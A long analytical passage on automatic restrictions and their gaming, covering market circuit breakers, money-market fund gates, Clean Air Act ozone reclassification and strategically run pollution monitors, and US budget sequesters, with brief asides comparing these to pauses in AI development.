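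The optimists anticipate this, so they begin to reduce their debts as the price approaches the threshold. That lowers the price and makes it more volatile, which makes a closure more likely. The effect is negligible when the threshold is far away and generally grows as the price falls, but it disappears just above the threshold, where a halt would be almost certain anyway. The breaker makes the very largest daily price swings less likely but moderately large ones more likely. Chen and colleagues also warn that a regulator who relies on price records from before a breaker existed will underestimate how often it fires, and so may set the threshold too close.

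The model leaves out the problems that circuit breakers are supposed to solve, such as missing information and failures of coordination. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) treats halts as the standard tool for containing a market run, a downward price spiral that resembles a bank run. A pause might help in such a run. The model also keeps the market closed until the end of the trading period, so it describes a closure for the rest of the day better than a 15-minute halt.

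The two halts of October 1997 differed in this way. The first was due to last half an hour, and the SEC staff found mixed evidence of a magnet effect. At 1:59 p.m. the Dow came within seven points of the trigger and then rose by about 70 points, and there was no rush of trading just before the halt. The second halt would close the market for the day, and nearly all the firms described its trigger as a strong magnet. Large companies' shares fell by 0.10% a minute as the market approached it, compared with 0.03% a minute before the first. But the fall did not speed up steadily as the trigger came closer, and the staff thought they could not settle the question from one volatile afternoon.

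### China, January 2016

After China's stock market fell sharply in 2015, the authorities introduced a circuit breaker at the start of 2016. A 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day.

The breaker came into force on Monday 4 January, and the index reached both thresholds that day. After the 15-minute halt at the 5% threshold, the index took only seven minutes to reach the 7% threshold. On Thursday 7 January it reached both again, and the whole session lasted half an hour. The authorities suspended the circuit breaker indefinitely that day, after it had closed the market on two of its four days in operation.

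The Chinese thresholds were only two percentage points apart, compared with six for the first two American ones, and crossing the second Chinese one had a much harsher consequence. When trading resumed after the first halt, everybody could see that a small further fall would lock them in until the next day. The model predicts the strongest rush to sell in this situation. Chinese shares are also more volatile than American ones in ordinary times, so a fall of 5% there is weaker evidence of a panic. In *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* (Vereckey), an article from MIT's business school, Hui Chen argues that China should have had a wider band than the United States.

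Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, found that the breakers failed to stabilise the market, slowed its adjustment to news and contributed to volatility and speculation. Prices might have fallen as far without them, and two days are a small sample. Still, the authorities introduced the breakers to calm the market, and there is little sign that they did.

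### The American halts of March 2020

The pandemic next tested the circuit breakers in March 2020, when the American market reached the 7% level on four days. The MWCB Working Group gives the times and prices.

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
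| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The group compared the halt days with January 2020 and with other volatile days that spring. Prices swung more on the halt days but settled soon after trading resumed, and every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. That is possible, but the exchanges were reviewing their own rule, and a comparison between days cannot rule out that selling eased for other reasons.

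In 2016, an advisory subcommittee had cited China's experience as a reason to widen the American 7% trigger to 10%. The Working Group rejected this and found no evidence of a magnet effect at 7% or 13%. Its main argument was that the index kept falling after each halt and stopped at a different level each time, so the triggers did not seem to attract it. This doesn't tell us much about the 7% trigger, because a magnet effect would pull the index down before the halt. The argument is stronger for the 13% trigger, which the index approached on 16 March but did not reach. On 11 March, the index also fell 6.07% without reaching 7%.

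Three of the four halts in March 2020 came within six minutes of the opening. Index futures had already fallen by their 5% limit overnight, so most of the fall had happened before share traders could try to sell ahead of a halt. Prices fell gradually only on 18 March, when the decline began at about 10:45 a.m. and took more than two hours to reach the trigger. The month was therefore a rather poor test of the magnet effect, despite the four halts.

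Researchers at the World Federation of Exchanges, the industry's trade body, studied the same days using records of individual trades and quotes. They found that selling pressure eased after the halts and that prices became more informative. Just before the halts, traders tended to avoid aggressive trading, which the researchers took as evidence against a magnet. However, a magnet could also lower prices by discouraging buyers, which would not necessarily produce a burst of aggressive trading. In 1997, some investors who had been buying earlier in the day withdrew as the first trigger approached.

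*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* uses a difference-in-differences method, which compares the changes in two groups over the same period. Immediately after trading resumed, prices were more volatile and the gap between buying and selling quotes was wider. But trading volume also rose, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen most. The paper concludes that the halts were helpful on balance.

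Because halts are rare, the published version of *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), studies how the market behaves near a trigger, whether or not it fires. According to Vereckey, they used trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 and measured how far the market was from the nearest threshold. As that distance shrank, trading volume rose and sharp falls became more likely. Volatility rose at an accelerating rate, as the model predicts. Falling markets tend to be volatile anyway, so it is hard to tell how much of this the breaker causes.

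All the American evidence from 2020 concerns 15-minute halts, so I would overstate the support these studies give either side if I ignored the length of the halts. The Working Group draws no conclusion about the 20% level, which would close the market for the day. The index has never come near that level under the present rules.

Chen also doubts that the halts of March 2020 were needed, since the futures market showed "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index's decline approached 7%. Chen wants regulators to look for direct evidence of disorderly trading instead of relying on price alone. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* suggests a trigger based on volatility, which weakens the magnet effect in its model. A fall in a well-known index is easier for everyone to check, but Winkelmann and Yao (2026) show in *Breaking news* that when a price-triggered halt comes immediately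 after economic news, the standard methods for measuring how much the news moved prices become unreliable. This makes it harder to tell whether the halt was justified.

### Money-fund gates

Money-market funds had a trigger for a much longer restriction. These funds invest in short-term debt and let investors withdraw on demand, so companies use them to store cash. Prime funds lend mainly to companies and banks. In 2008, one prime fund lost money on the collapse of Lehman Brothers, and investors rushed to withdraw from other prime funds too. The SEC responded in 2010 by requiring funds to hold at least 30% of their assets in cash or in securities they could turn into cash within a week. In 2014 it made falling below that minimum a trigger, effective October 2016.

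If a prime fund's liquid share fell below 30%, its board could choose to charge investors up to 2% to withdraw, or to stop withdrawals (a "gate") for up to ten business days in any 90-day period. The board had to lift a gate on the next business day if the liquid share was back at 30%. This reverses the usual design, because people decided whether to impose the restriction and a timer or a measurement ended it. Funds also had to publish their liquid share every day.

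The SEC hoped gates would give investors time to cool off. Two of its five commissioners voted against the rule, and Commissioner Kara Stein warned that "investors will have a strong incentive to rush to redeem ahead of others".

In the two weeks from 9 March 2020, investors withdrew $96 billion from institutional prime funds, about 30% of the total. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions*, found that withdrawals sped up significantly as a fund's liquid share approached the 30% threshold. A fund whose liquid share was one standard deviation lower lost an extra 1% of its assets a day, a third of the average daily outflow.

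Li and colleagues tested in several ways whether investors fled those funds simply because the funds were short of cash. If so, investors should have cared even more about how much a fund could raise within one day, but that figure, which had no gate attached, did not explain the withdrawals. In 2008, when prime funds suffered a similar run and had no gates, withdrawals did not speed up near 30%. The result also held when they counted only changes in liquidity from securities already due to mature on a given day, which the panic could not have affected. This evidence is much stronger than the evidence for the magnet effect in shares.

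Paying withdrawals from liquid assets made matters worse, because it moved a fund closer to the trigger. A fund with $100 million, of which $40 million is liquid, falls to 30% liquid after paying out about $14 million. To pay out $30 million and still be 30% liquid, it would have to start with $51 million in liquid assets.

Managers therefore avoided using the reserve the rules had made them build. The SEC's *Money Market Fund Reforms* (2023) says they had an incentive to sell longer-term debt instead, when hardly anyone was buying it. This is a form of gaming, since it kept the published number above 30% while the funds and the markets around them were in trouble. Some fund companies replied that money funds had not been a major cause of the wider shortage of cash.

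No fund imposed a gate or a fee, so the possibility alone was enough to cause the damage. Only one fund fell below the 30% threshold. It kept allowing withdrawals, investors kept taking money out, and in July it decided to shut down. The run eased after the US Federal Reserve began lending to banks so that they could buy the funds' assets.

In 2023 the SEC abolished the gates and stopped tying fees to the 30% level. It raised the minimum share of weekly liquid assets to 50% and required institutional prime funds to charge a fee when net withdrawals exceed 5% of their assets. Investors may still try to withdraw before a fee applies, but the SEC had found that they feared being locked in more than paying a fee.

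### When a threshold causes a run

An investor deciding whether to leave a fund makes the same calculation as the governor deciding whether to evacuate a city. Suppose a company keeps $10 million in a prime fund to pay wages. Moving it to a safer fund for a month costs $2,500 in lost interest, and a ten-day gate would cost $250,000 in late wages and emergency loans. The company should move its money once the chance of a gate exceeds 1%. If a gate could last only one day and cost $25,000, the company could wait until the chance was 10%.

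The length of the restriction therefore affects how early investors start withdrawing money. Each withdrawal also brings the fund closer to its threshold, which gives the remaining investors more reason to leave. Reactors do not have this problem, because the pressure in a reactor does not depend on where engineers set the limit.

Letting a board decide whether to impose a gate did not help the money funds. Investors did not know whether the board would act, but they knew the level at which it could, and they lost little by withdrawing their money.

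This is a reason against discretionary loosening wherever those subject to a restriction can act before it starts. They have more reason to hurry if they don't know how long the restriction will last. An AI developer that expects its next test to trigger a long pause could release a model before running the test. A short, predictable review would reduce that incentive, and a rule forbidding release until the test is complete would remove most of the opportunity.

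## US air-quality law: automatic penalties and gamed monitors

The Clean Air Act, the main American law on air pollution, comes closer to the full design than the trading halts or money-fund gates do. An area that misses a deadline for reducing its ozone automatically moves into a stricter legal class. It can return to normal status only if the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approves.

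Ground-level ozone is the main ingredient of smog and irritates the lungs. To judge whether an area meets its ozone standard, the EPA takes the highest eight-hour average on each day, finds the fourth-highest of those figures in each year, and averages the results over three years. Under the standard it set in 2015, that three-year average must be no more than 70 parts per billion.

### Moving up and getting out

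The EPA labels areas that meet the standard "attainment" and areas that don't "nonattainment". Nonattainment areas fall into five classes of increasing severity (Marginal, Moderate, Serious, Severe and Extreme), each with its own deadline for meeting the standard. The statute gives the EPA six months after a deadline to determine whether an area met it. If the EPA finds that the area did not, the area moves up "by operation of law", without a separate decision, to the next class or to the one that matches its pollution, whichever is higher. Severe and Extreme areas are exempt from this rule.

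A stricter class brings more obligations. In a Moderate area, for example, the state must require reasonably available pollution controls at many more sources of volatile organic compounds, which help form ozone. Stricter classes also have later deadlines, so a state that needs more time may ask to be moved to one.

To get an area released, the state's governor must apply and the EPA must find that the area meets the standard, that the EPA has fully approved the state's clean-up plan, that the improvement comes from permanent and enforceable cuts in emissions, that the EPA has approved a maintenance plan for keeping the air clean, and that the state has met all the other requirements that apply to the area. The maintenance plan must cover at least ten years, and the state must submit another after eight years, according to Counsel Stack's *42 U.S.C. § 7505a*. The public can comment before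 the EPA decides.

The requirement that cuts be permanent is a good reason to have a person decide when to release an area. A few cool summers or a recession can lower ozone temporarily, and a rule based only on the readings would release the area. Someone has to ask why the readings improved, which is close to the question nobody at Salem asked before restarting the reactor.

An intermediate step suspends some planning obligations when the EPA determines that an area's readings meet the standard. The obligations resume if the EPA finds that the area no longer meets it.

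### Detroit, 2018 to 2026

Detroit has been through this procedure twice. Most of the dates up to 2023 come from *Sierra Club v. EPA* (2025), a ruling by the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2018 | The EPA places Detroit in the Marginal class, with a deadline of 3 August 2021 |
| January 2022 | Michigan applies for release, using readings from 2019 to 2021 |
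| March 2022 | The EPA proposes to release Detroit |
| April 2022 | The EPA proposes to find that Detroit missed the 2021 deadline |
| June 2022 | Ozone exceeds the limit on two days, and Michigan later blames smoke from Canadian wildfires |
| 1 February 2023 | The EPA confirms the missed deadline, and Detroit moves up to Moderate |
| 1 March 2023 | Michigan's plan for additional pollution controls is due, but the state does not submit it |
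| 19 May 2023 | The EPA releases Detroit |
| 5 December 2025 | The court cancels the release |
| November 2026 | The EPA finds that Detroit met its Moderate deadline of 3 August 2024 |
| 2 December 2026 | The EPA releases Detroit again |

In the spring of 2022, the EPA proposed both to release Detroit from nonattainment status and to penalise it by moving it to the Moderate class. Both proposals could be correct because they used air-quality data from different three-year periods. But Detroit spent only three and a half months in the Moderate class, and Michigan never submitted the plan for additional controls that the class required.

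The EPA argued that a state had to meet only the requirements that were due before it applied for release, so a state that expected a penalty could avoid most of it by applying early. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued. The court ruled that a state must have met every applicable requirement "at the time of redesignation", as the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* puts it. The EPA's reading amounted to rewriting, since the trigger was met but its consequence no longer bound anyone. The agency did this openly, in a published rule that the Sierra Club could challenge, but the court took two and a half years to cancel the release.

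The second release has a similar problem. According to Headwaters Wire's *EPA redesignates Detroit area to attainment of 2015 ozone standards* (2026), the EPA approved a maintenance plan that runs to 2040. It gave Michigan until 5 December 2026 to submit and carry out most of the Moderate requirements, and until December 2030 for basic vehicle inspections. The release took effect on 2 December, three days before the first of those deadlines. Detroit's case could return to court over whether a state "has met" requirements that are not yet due.

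Release makes the most difference to new factories. A new plant in a nonattainment area must use the technology with the lowest achievable emissions, whatever it costs, whereas regulators can take cost into account in an attainment area. When the EPA (2026) proposed releasing Detroit and two other Michigan areas, it emphasised that existing controls would stay in place.

### Waiting for the finding

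An area moves to a stricter class automatically, but only after the EPA finds that it missed its deadline. For Detroit, that finding was due in February 2022 and came a year late. By then, the EPA's proposed due date for the new controls, 1 January 2023, had passed, so the agency had to postpone it.

Detroit was not unusual. Eleven areas missed a deadline of 20 July 2015 under an older ozone standard but moved up only when EPA's *Determinations of Attainment by the Attainment Date, Extensions of the Attainment Date* (2016) took effect more than ten months later. The same rule gave eight other areas one more year. LegalFix's *§ 7511. Classifications and attainment dates* allows such an extension if the state has kept all its commitments and ozone has exceeded the limit no more than once in the preceding year.

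The EPA's *State Implementation Plan Submittal Deadlines and Implementation Requirements for Reclassified* (2025), adopted in January, sets default deadlines for areas that are later moved into a more serious category. States should therefore know in advance how long they will have, although the EPA could still issue its findings late.

The process can also stall before it begins. In 2024, the EPA lowered the annual limit for fine particles (PM2.5, or soot) to 9 micrograms per cubic metre. It missed the 7 February 2026 deadline for deciding which areas met the new limit. Jones (2026) reports in *EPA PM2.5 Ruling Sets 2027 Compliance Path* that a federal judge ruled against the agency on 17 July and ordered it to finish by 6 February 2027. A state does not have to start planning how to clean up an area until the EPA labels it nonattainment, so an agency can postpone a stricter standard for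 a year by doing nothing.

The judge could intervene because Congress had set a deadline in the statute. Without a deadline for the finding that triggers it, an automatic penalty can be delayed indefinitely, and there is no specific day on which the official has broken the law.

### Exceptional events

A state can ask the EPA to ignore readings affected by an "exceptional event". The event must have been beyond reasonable control and either natural or a human activity unlikely to recur in the same place. The state must show a clear causal connection between the event and the high reading.

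Excluding a few days can decide whether an area passes. Suppose an area's fourth-highest readings in the first two years are 68 and 70, and its six highest in the third year are 82, 80, 77, 75, 72 and 71. The fourth-highest that year is 75, so the three-year average is 71 and the area fails. If the EPA excludes the two worst days because of smoke, the fourth-highest becomes 71, the average falls to 69.7, and the area passes.

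Detroit's first release depended on excluding ozone readings from 24 and 25 June 2022. The Sierra Club pointed out that a regional screening method showed no unusual peak in fine particles on those days, and that brown carbon, a marker of smoke, had peaked on 23 June. The EPA replied that a cold front had brought smoky air from Canada, which then sank to the ground, and that local weather and emissions did not explain the ozone. The Sixth Circuit found this explanation reasonable, but judges defer to the agency on scientific questions, so the ruling does not establish that smoke caused the high readings. Such lawsuits are rare, according to E&E News' *Court backs EPA’s use of compliance waiver for Detroit smog* (2025), so in most cases the EPA's view is final.

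Smoke mattered again after the court cancelled the release. In February 2026, Michigan asked the EPA to exclude readings from June 2023. The EPA agreed within five weeks, and Detroit met its 2024 deadline only with those readings excluded, according to Headwaters Wire's *EPA finds Detroit area met 2015 ozone standards by 2024 deadline* (2026). Otherwise the area would have faced reclassification as Serious. *Activists resist efforts to eliminate some air pollution data from Detroit’s records* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that Michigan has since asked to exclude pollution data for 21 smoky days, over the objections of local activists.

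Whether these exclusions are fair depends on the trigger's purpose. Ignoring smoke from Canada is correct if the trigger is meant to identify states that tolerate too much local pollution, but if it is meant to protect people's lungs, the smoke is part of the danger. The statute is meant to do both. Another provision, also on govinfo, covers states that can prove they would have met the standard without pollution from abroad.

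Even under the first interpretation, the correction works in only one direction, because states ask the EPA to remove unusually bad days while unusually clean ones stay in the average. The problem is growing because smoke from larger wildfires is reversing more than a decade of progress against smog, according to a study covered in *Wildfires are making the US smoggy again, reversing progress on cleaner air* (Borenstein, 2026).

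### Monitors with a published schedule

States and local agencies run the monitors whose readings can bring penalties on them. Many particle monitors run only one day in six, because staff have to collect the filters and send them to a laboratory. The EPA publishes the sampling schedule a year ahead, so a city could in principle reduce pollution on monitored days.

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, tested this with NASA satellite data from 2001 to 2013. A satellite passes over every day, whether or not the ground monitor is running. Zou compared particle levels on monitored and unmonitored days at 1,193 monitoring sites in 563 counties. Because the six-day cycle moves through the days of the week, ordinary weekly patterns should cancel out.

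The air was 1.6% more polluted on unmonitored days, about the same as the average difference between weekdays and weekends. The five unmonitored days did not differ significantly from one another. When a county's particle level in the previous month exceeded the annual limit, which was then 15 micrograms, the gap was more than 7%. If that gap lasted all year, a place with 16 micrograms on unmonitored days would record just under 15 on monitored days and appear to comply. When recent levels were far below the limit, Zou found no gap.

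Several checks make an innocent explanation unlikely. There was no gap around monitors that ran every day, or around monitors that followed the six-day calendar but measured hazardous pollutants with no legal limit. At 490 monitoring sites, a gap of 2.1% disappeared after the site closed. Pollution rose there on what had been monitored days and hardly changed on the others, which suggests that somebody had been suppressing it on those days.

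Zou could not identify the people responsible, but found evidence that local governments were involved. When these governments expect bad air, they issue public warnings asking residents to drive less and save energy. In 346 cities and other areas, a warning was 10% more likely to begin on a monitored day. The difference amounts to only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, so other methods must explain much of the pollution gap between monitored and unmonitored days. Large gaps were more common in counties with many wood-products factories, which often have spare capacity and can move production to another day.

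The satellite measures the whole column of air once each morning, while a ground monitor samples the air people breathe, usually over 24 hours. The study also does not cover ozone, which automatic instruments can measure continuously. For particles, more frequent monitoring seems to help. At sites that took samples every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and not statistically significant. In 1993, the EPA estimated that daily monitoring costs about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for monitoring every sixth day.

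### Monitors that stop before bad days

Monitors that are supposed to run every day can still miss days. In September 2013, aides to New Jersey's governor closed lanes leading to the George Washington Bridge as political revenge, causing days of traffic jams. A particle monitor in nearby Jersey City recorded nothing for 13 days around that time, its longest gap in a decade. The EPA blamed the gap on an equipment fault.

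Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, looked for a wider pattern by comparing the monitor's record with 21 pollution alerts between 2007 and 2014, which show when the local government expected bad air. The monitor normally produced data on 88% of days. That figure fell by 10 percentage points in the week around an alert, and by almost 29 on the alert day and the day before. They then moved the alerts to random dates 5,000 times, and only 1.4% of the trials produced a change as large as the 10-point drop.

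They applied the same test to 1,359 monitors of six pollutants, including ozone. About 12%, or 160, showed a statistically significant change around alerts. Chance alone would flag about 5%, or 68, so many of the 160 were probably flagged by chance. But the excess over chance came from monitors that collected less data around alerts, and the flagged monitors were clustered. In Phoenix, 23 of the 86 monitors tested were flagged, while Chicago, Sacramento and Philadelphia had very few. A monitor in a nonattainment county was 64% more likely to be flagged than one elsewhere in the same state.

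The rules make this kind of selection easy. A monitor can usually miss up to a quarter of its scheduled readings in each three-month period, or about 22 days, without consequences, and the EPA ignores the missing days. This helps a polluted area if the missing days are its worst ones. For ozone, if a monitor misses the three worst days of the year, the seventh-highest reading is reported as the fourth-highest. Switching the monitor off altogether would not help, because the EPA can find a violation of the particle limit from as few as 11 days of data. A company that tests its own AI models can similarly choose what it measures.

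EPA officials suggested to Mu and colleagues that agencies might take monitors offline for maintenance before a pollution episode so that they would work properly during it. The researchers replied that the shutdowns had caused the monitors to miss the peaks. That undermines the explanation but does not prove intent, since an agency could be bad at scheduling maintenance. The test also works only where local governments issue alerts. It is probably most useful for deciding where federal inspectors should look.

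The researchers suggest filling in missing days with estimates from nearby monitors, which would remove much of the incentive to skip them. That method predicts particle levels fairly well, but other monitors were close enough for only 39% of the missing readings. Satellite-based estimates can cover the rest.

Having outside companies run the monitors is a less promising solution. After such a reform in China, the companies became more likely to win other contracts from the local governments whose air they monitored, according to *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026). Once they had such a contract, reported fine-particle pollution fell by 6%, while satellite measurements did not change.

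### How long restrictions last

The EPA does lift these restrictions, but slowly. It took 16 months to grant Michigan's first ozone request for Detroit. It granted a separate request, for sulphur dioxide, in April 2026 after 11 months. Each pollutant has its own restriction and its own application, so a polluted city can spend years working through them.

With the smoky days excluded, Detroit's ozone has met the standard in every three-year period since 2019–2021. Between January 2022 and December 2026, Detroit was in nonattainment for about 26 of 59 months (44%), if the court's ruling is counted from February 2026, when it took effect. That is a heavy burden if the air was clean enough. But nine of those months resulted from a release that the court found unlawful, and Michigan could have avoided them by adopting the controls on time.

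The EPA is now releasing areas quite readily. In July 2026, it proposed to release Berrien and Muskegon in western Michigan, seven months after the state applied. In December, it proposed to release both the Missouri and Illinois parts of the St. Louis area, according to AiSeek's *EPA proposes attainment redesignations for both Missouri and Illinois portions* (2026). Law360's *NRDC Says EPA Let Cleveland Polluters Dodge Smog Cuts* reports that an environmental group is also challenging the EPA's approval of Ohio's smog plan for Cleveland, which the group calls a "free pass" for major polluters. At present, the greater danger seems to be that the EPA will loosen restrictions too readily, rather than that restrictions will tighten and never loosen.

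The restrictions are expensive. Zou cites estimates that nonattainment reduces manufacturers' productivity by the equivalent of about $20 billion in revenue a year, and that the rules cost displaced workers around $8 billion. But several studies have found cleaner air near the monitors that recorded violations. Mu and colleagues estimate that a county loses health benefits worth about $67 million a year for each strategically run monitor, because it avoids restrictions that would have cleaned its air. This estimate is rough and depends on having identified the right monitors, but it suggests that the restrictions have substantial benefits where they apply.

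Planet Detroit (2025) reports that a monitor on East 7 Mile Road in Detroit has recorded ozone above 70 parts per billion throughout the past decade. An area can have such readings and still meet the standard, because the standard leaves out the three worst days of each year and any days the EPA has excluded. The neighbourhood around the monitor has one of the highest asthma hospitalisation rates in Michigan.

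## Automatic US budget cuts and the legislature that kept changing them

Unlike states under the Clean Air Act, Congress can amend any limit it sets for itself. Since 1985 it has passed several laws that automatically cut federal spending if the deficit, or new legislation that adds to it, exceeds a limit. Such a cut, called a sequester, takes roughly the same percentage from every programme that is not exempt. It takes effect without a vote, but stopping it requires a new law, which needs a majority in the House of Representatives, usually 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature. These requirements would make a sequester hard to stop if the people deciding whether to stop it were not also the people the rule restrains.

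### The deficit targets of 1985

The federal deficit reached $212 billion in the 1985 fiscal year, or 5.1% of the country's economic output. (A fiscal year starts in October and takes its name from the calendar year in which it ends.) That December, President Reagan signed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, named after its three Senate sponsors. It set a deficit limit that would fall every year and reach zero in 1991, but left Congress and the president to agree on which taxes to raise or programmes to cut.

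Each August, officials projected the deficit for the coming fiscal year. In most years, a projection up to $10 billion over the target had no consequence. If the projection was higher, Congress had until October to pass savings of its own. If Congress didn't, the president had to order cuts equal to the whole excess, including the first $10 billion, with half coming from defence and half from everything else.

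The cuts were meant to be unpleasant. Senator Phil Gramm later testified that the aim was to "have the threat of the sequester force compromise and action". The exemptions weakened this threat. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011), critics argued that supporters of exempt programmes such as Social Security and Medicaid had less reason to bargain. The exemptions also led to larger cuts for the other programmes, even if Congress had already trimmed them that year.

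The August projection also encouraged gaming. Later updates counted new laws but kept the same economic assumptions, so agencies could delay a payment until after the measured period. Selling a government asset would lower one year's deficit without changing spending or taxes in later years.

The targets soon proved too hard to meet, and in 1987 Congress replaced them.

| Fiscal year | Deficit target in the 1985 law | Deficit target in the 1987 law |
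|---|---|---|
| 1986 | $171.9 billion | – |
| 1987 | $144 billion | – |
| 1988 | $108 billion | $144 billion |
| 1989 | $72 billion | $136 billion |
| 1990 | $36 billion | $100 billion |
| 1991 | 0 | $64 billion |
| 1992 | – | $28 billion |
| 1993 | – | 0 |

The new schedule postponed a balanced budget by two years. It required a reduction of only $8 billion for 1989, followed by $36 billion for 1990, when a new president would be in office.

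The deficit targets led to three sequesters. The first cut $11.7 billion in 1986, and Congress let it stand in full. The second, for $20 billion, lasted two months until a budget deal replaced it in December 1987. The stock market had crashed the day before it took effect, so the crash also put pressure on the negotiators. Congress reduced the third, for 1990, from $16.1 billion to $4.55 billion. Keith (2004) found in *Budget Sequesters* that the deficit exceeded its target by an average of about $60 billion in those three years.

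### Who may set off the cuts

Under the 1985 law, two offices estimated the deficit: the president's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which works for Congress. They sent their figures to the Comptroller General, the head of GAO, who reviewed them and reported the necessary cuts to the president. The president then had to order exactly those cuts.

Mike Synar, a congressman who had voted against the law, sued within hours of its signing. A union of government employees also sued, because the first cuts had denied its members a benefit increase. In July 1986 the Supreme Court ruled seven to two in *Bowsher v. Synar* that the Comptroller General could not have this role.

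The majority reasoned that reviewing the estimates took judgement, so whoever did it was carrying out a law. The constitution does not let Congress carry out laws, and Congress therefore cannot give that job to an officer it can dismiss. The president appoints Comptrollers General, but Congress could remove them for "inefficiency" or "neglect of duty", among other grounds. The law's defenders replied that Comptrollers General act independently in practice. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because Congress could interpret those grounds broadly enough to punish almost any decision it disliked.

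The case was about the separation of powers, and nobody had shown that the Comptroller General had distorted a figure to please Congress. Still, the reasoning applies to any trigger that needs a person to decide whether its conditions have been met. If the party the trigger binds can dismiss that person, it has some control over whether the trigger fires.

Congress had expected a challenge and written a fallback into the law. A joint committee would put the same cuts to a vote in both houses, and they would take effect only if Congress passed them and the president signed. Without the Comptroller General, tightening was therefore no longer automatic. The 1987 law made it automatic again by making the director of OMB responsible for the report that determined the cuts. This solved the constitutional problem, but the director works for the president, who also has an interest in what the report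 concludes because he proposes budgets and signs spending bills. To limit the director's discretion, Congress required OMB to use CBO's technical methods and explain any differences.

### New rules in 1990

For the 1991 fiscal year, the deficit target was $64 billion, but OMB projected a deficit of $147.3 billion. Closing the gap would have required cutting about a third of all non-exempt spending. With that cut approaching, President George H. W. Bush and congressional leaders agreed on a plan to reduce deficits by $500 billion over five years. The agreement is the best evidence that Gramm's idea could work, although it also abandoned the fixed targets.

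Two rules took their place. One capped discretionary spending, the part of the budget that Congress sets each year. The other, "pay-as-you-go", covered taxes and mandatory spending, meaning benefits such as Medicare that continue without an annual vote. Together, new laws in these areas could not add to the deficit.

A recession increases the deficit even if Congress does nothing, so the old trigger could fire for reasons that legislators did not control, although an escape clause let Congress suspend the targets in a war or when growth was very weak. The 1990 rules measured only what Congress enacted. That made them fairer and easier to obey, but they did not limit the growth of existing programmes.

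For most of the 1990s, Congress obeyed the budget rules. The only sequester that stood, in 1991, cut $13 from every $1 million of domestic discretionary spending. Keith (2002), in *Techniques for Preventing a Budget Sequester*, also describes three occasions when Congress made pay-as-you-go stricter by deleting recorded savings, including $505 billion for 1994 to 1998, so that later laws could not use them to offset new costs.

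The restraint weakened once the budget was in surplus. Between late 1999 and early 2002, Congress deleted recorded costs that would have triggered cuts of $10.5 billion in one year and $130.3 billion in the next. In December 2002 it set all remaining balances to zero, which ended the scheme.

### The cuts of 2013

The Budget Control Act of 2011 brought back caps on discretionary spending for ten years. It also set up a committee of members from both houses to find further savings. If Congress did not enact at least $1.2 trillion of those savings, automatic cuts would begin in January 2013.

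The cuts were supposed to be so unpleasant that the threat of them would force an agreement, but this time the committee failed to reach one. Congress postponed the cuts until March and reduced them by $24 billion, and then they took effect.

The restriction included a lower set of caps, which Congress raised in 2013, 2015, 2018 and 2019, each time for two years. The increases grew from about $44 billion for 2014 to $168 billion for 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Control Act* (2019).

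In 2018, Congress reversed about three quarters of the automatic cut and left the rest in place. The Congressional Research Service's *Discretionary Spending Levels Under the Bipartisan Budget Act of 2018* puts the old level of spending, adjusted for inflation, at $1,252 billion for that year. The automatic process would have reduced it to $1,065 billion, but Congress raised the caps to $1,208 billion.

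The other part was an annual percentage cut in mandatory spending. It was due to end in 2021, but Congress extended it whenever it raised the caps, and again in later laws. It now runs through 2032 for most of the affected programmes and into 2033 for Medicare. OMB (2026) expects it to save $38.2 billion in the 2027 fiscal year, of which $27.4 billion comes from a 2% cut to Medicare and a few other health programmes.

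Congress voted for every extension, so difficulty in reversing the cuts did not cause this ratchet-like pattern. Savings several years away helped offset immediate spending increases. This is the time-inconsistency problem again, since legislators find it easier to promise a cut than to make one. Surprisingly, they have kept this promise, perhaps because a 2% cut is small enough to tolerate.

### Balances that never lead to a cut

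Congress revived pay-as-you-go in 2010. OMB records the estimated cost of new tax and mandatory-spending laws on two scorecards, one averaged over five years and one over ten. If a year's laws add $10 billion to deficits over five years and $40 billion over ten, the first scorecard shows $2 billion a year and the second $4 billion. Balances carry over from year to year. If either scorecard shows a cost for the current year when Congress finishes its session, the president must order cuts to cover the larger of the two.

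No president has ever had to. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory PAYGO and Budget Reconciliation Legislation* (2026) gives most of the recent history.

| Date | What Congress did |
|---|---|
| March 2021 | Passed a pandemic relief law that added about $1.9 trillion to deficits over ten years |
| December 2021 | Moved the costs recorded for 2022 to 2023 |
| December 2022 | Moved the costs recorded for 2023 and 2024 to 2025 |
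| December 2024 | Erased all balances, including $2.4 trillion on the ten-year scorecard |
| July 2025 | Passed a tax and spending law that added $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years, by the usual method of counting |
| November 2025 | Erased all balances again, including $4.4 trillion on the ten-year scorecard |

Postponing the cuts made them less believable because the postponed costs piled up. If the scorecard lists $100 billion in costs each year, postponing them as Congress did in 2021 and 2022 leaves $400 billion due in 2025.

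In August 2025, CBO (2025) estimated that the president would have to cut $415 billion in the 2026 fiscal year unless Congress acted. The pay-as-you-go law limits Medicare cuts to 4%, or about $45 billion, so the other $370 billion would have had to come from other programmes. The 2011 law's cuts apply to much the same programmes, and OMB counts only about $174 billion outside health care that is subject to them. The government therefore probably could not have carried out the pay-as-you-go cut, even with unanimous support.

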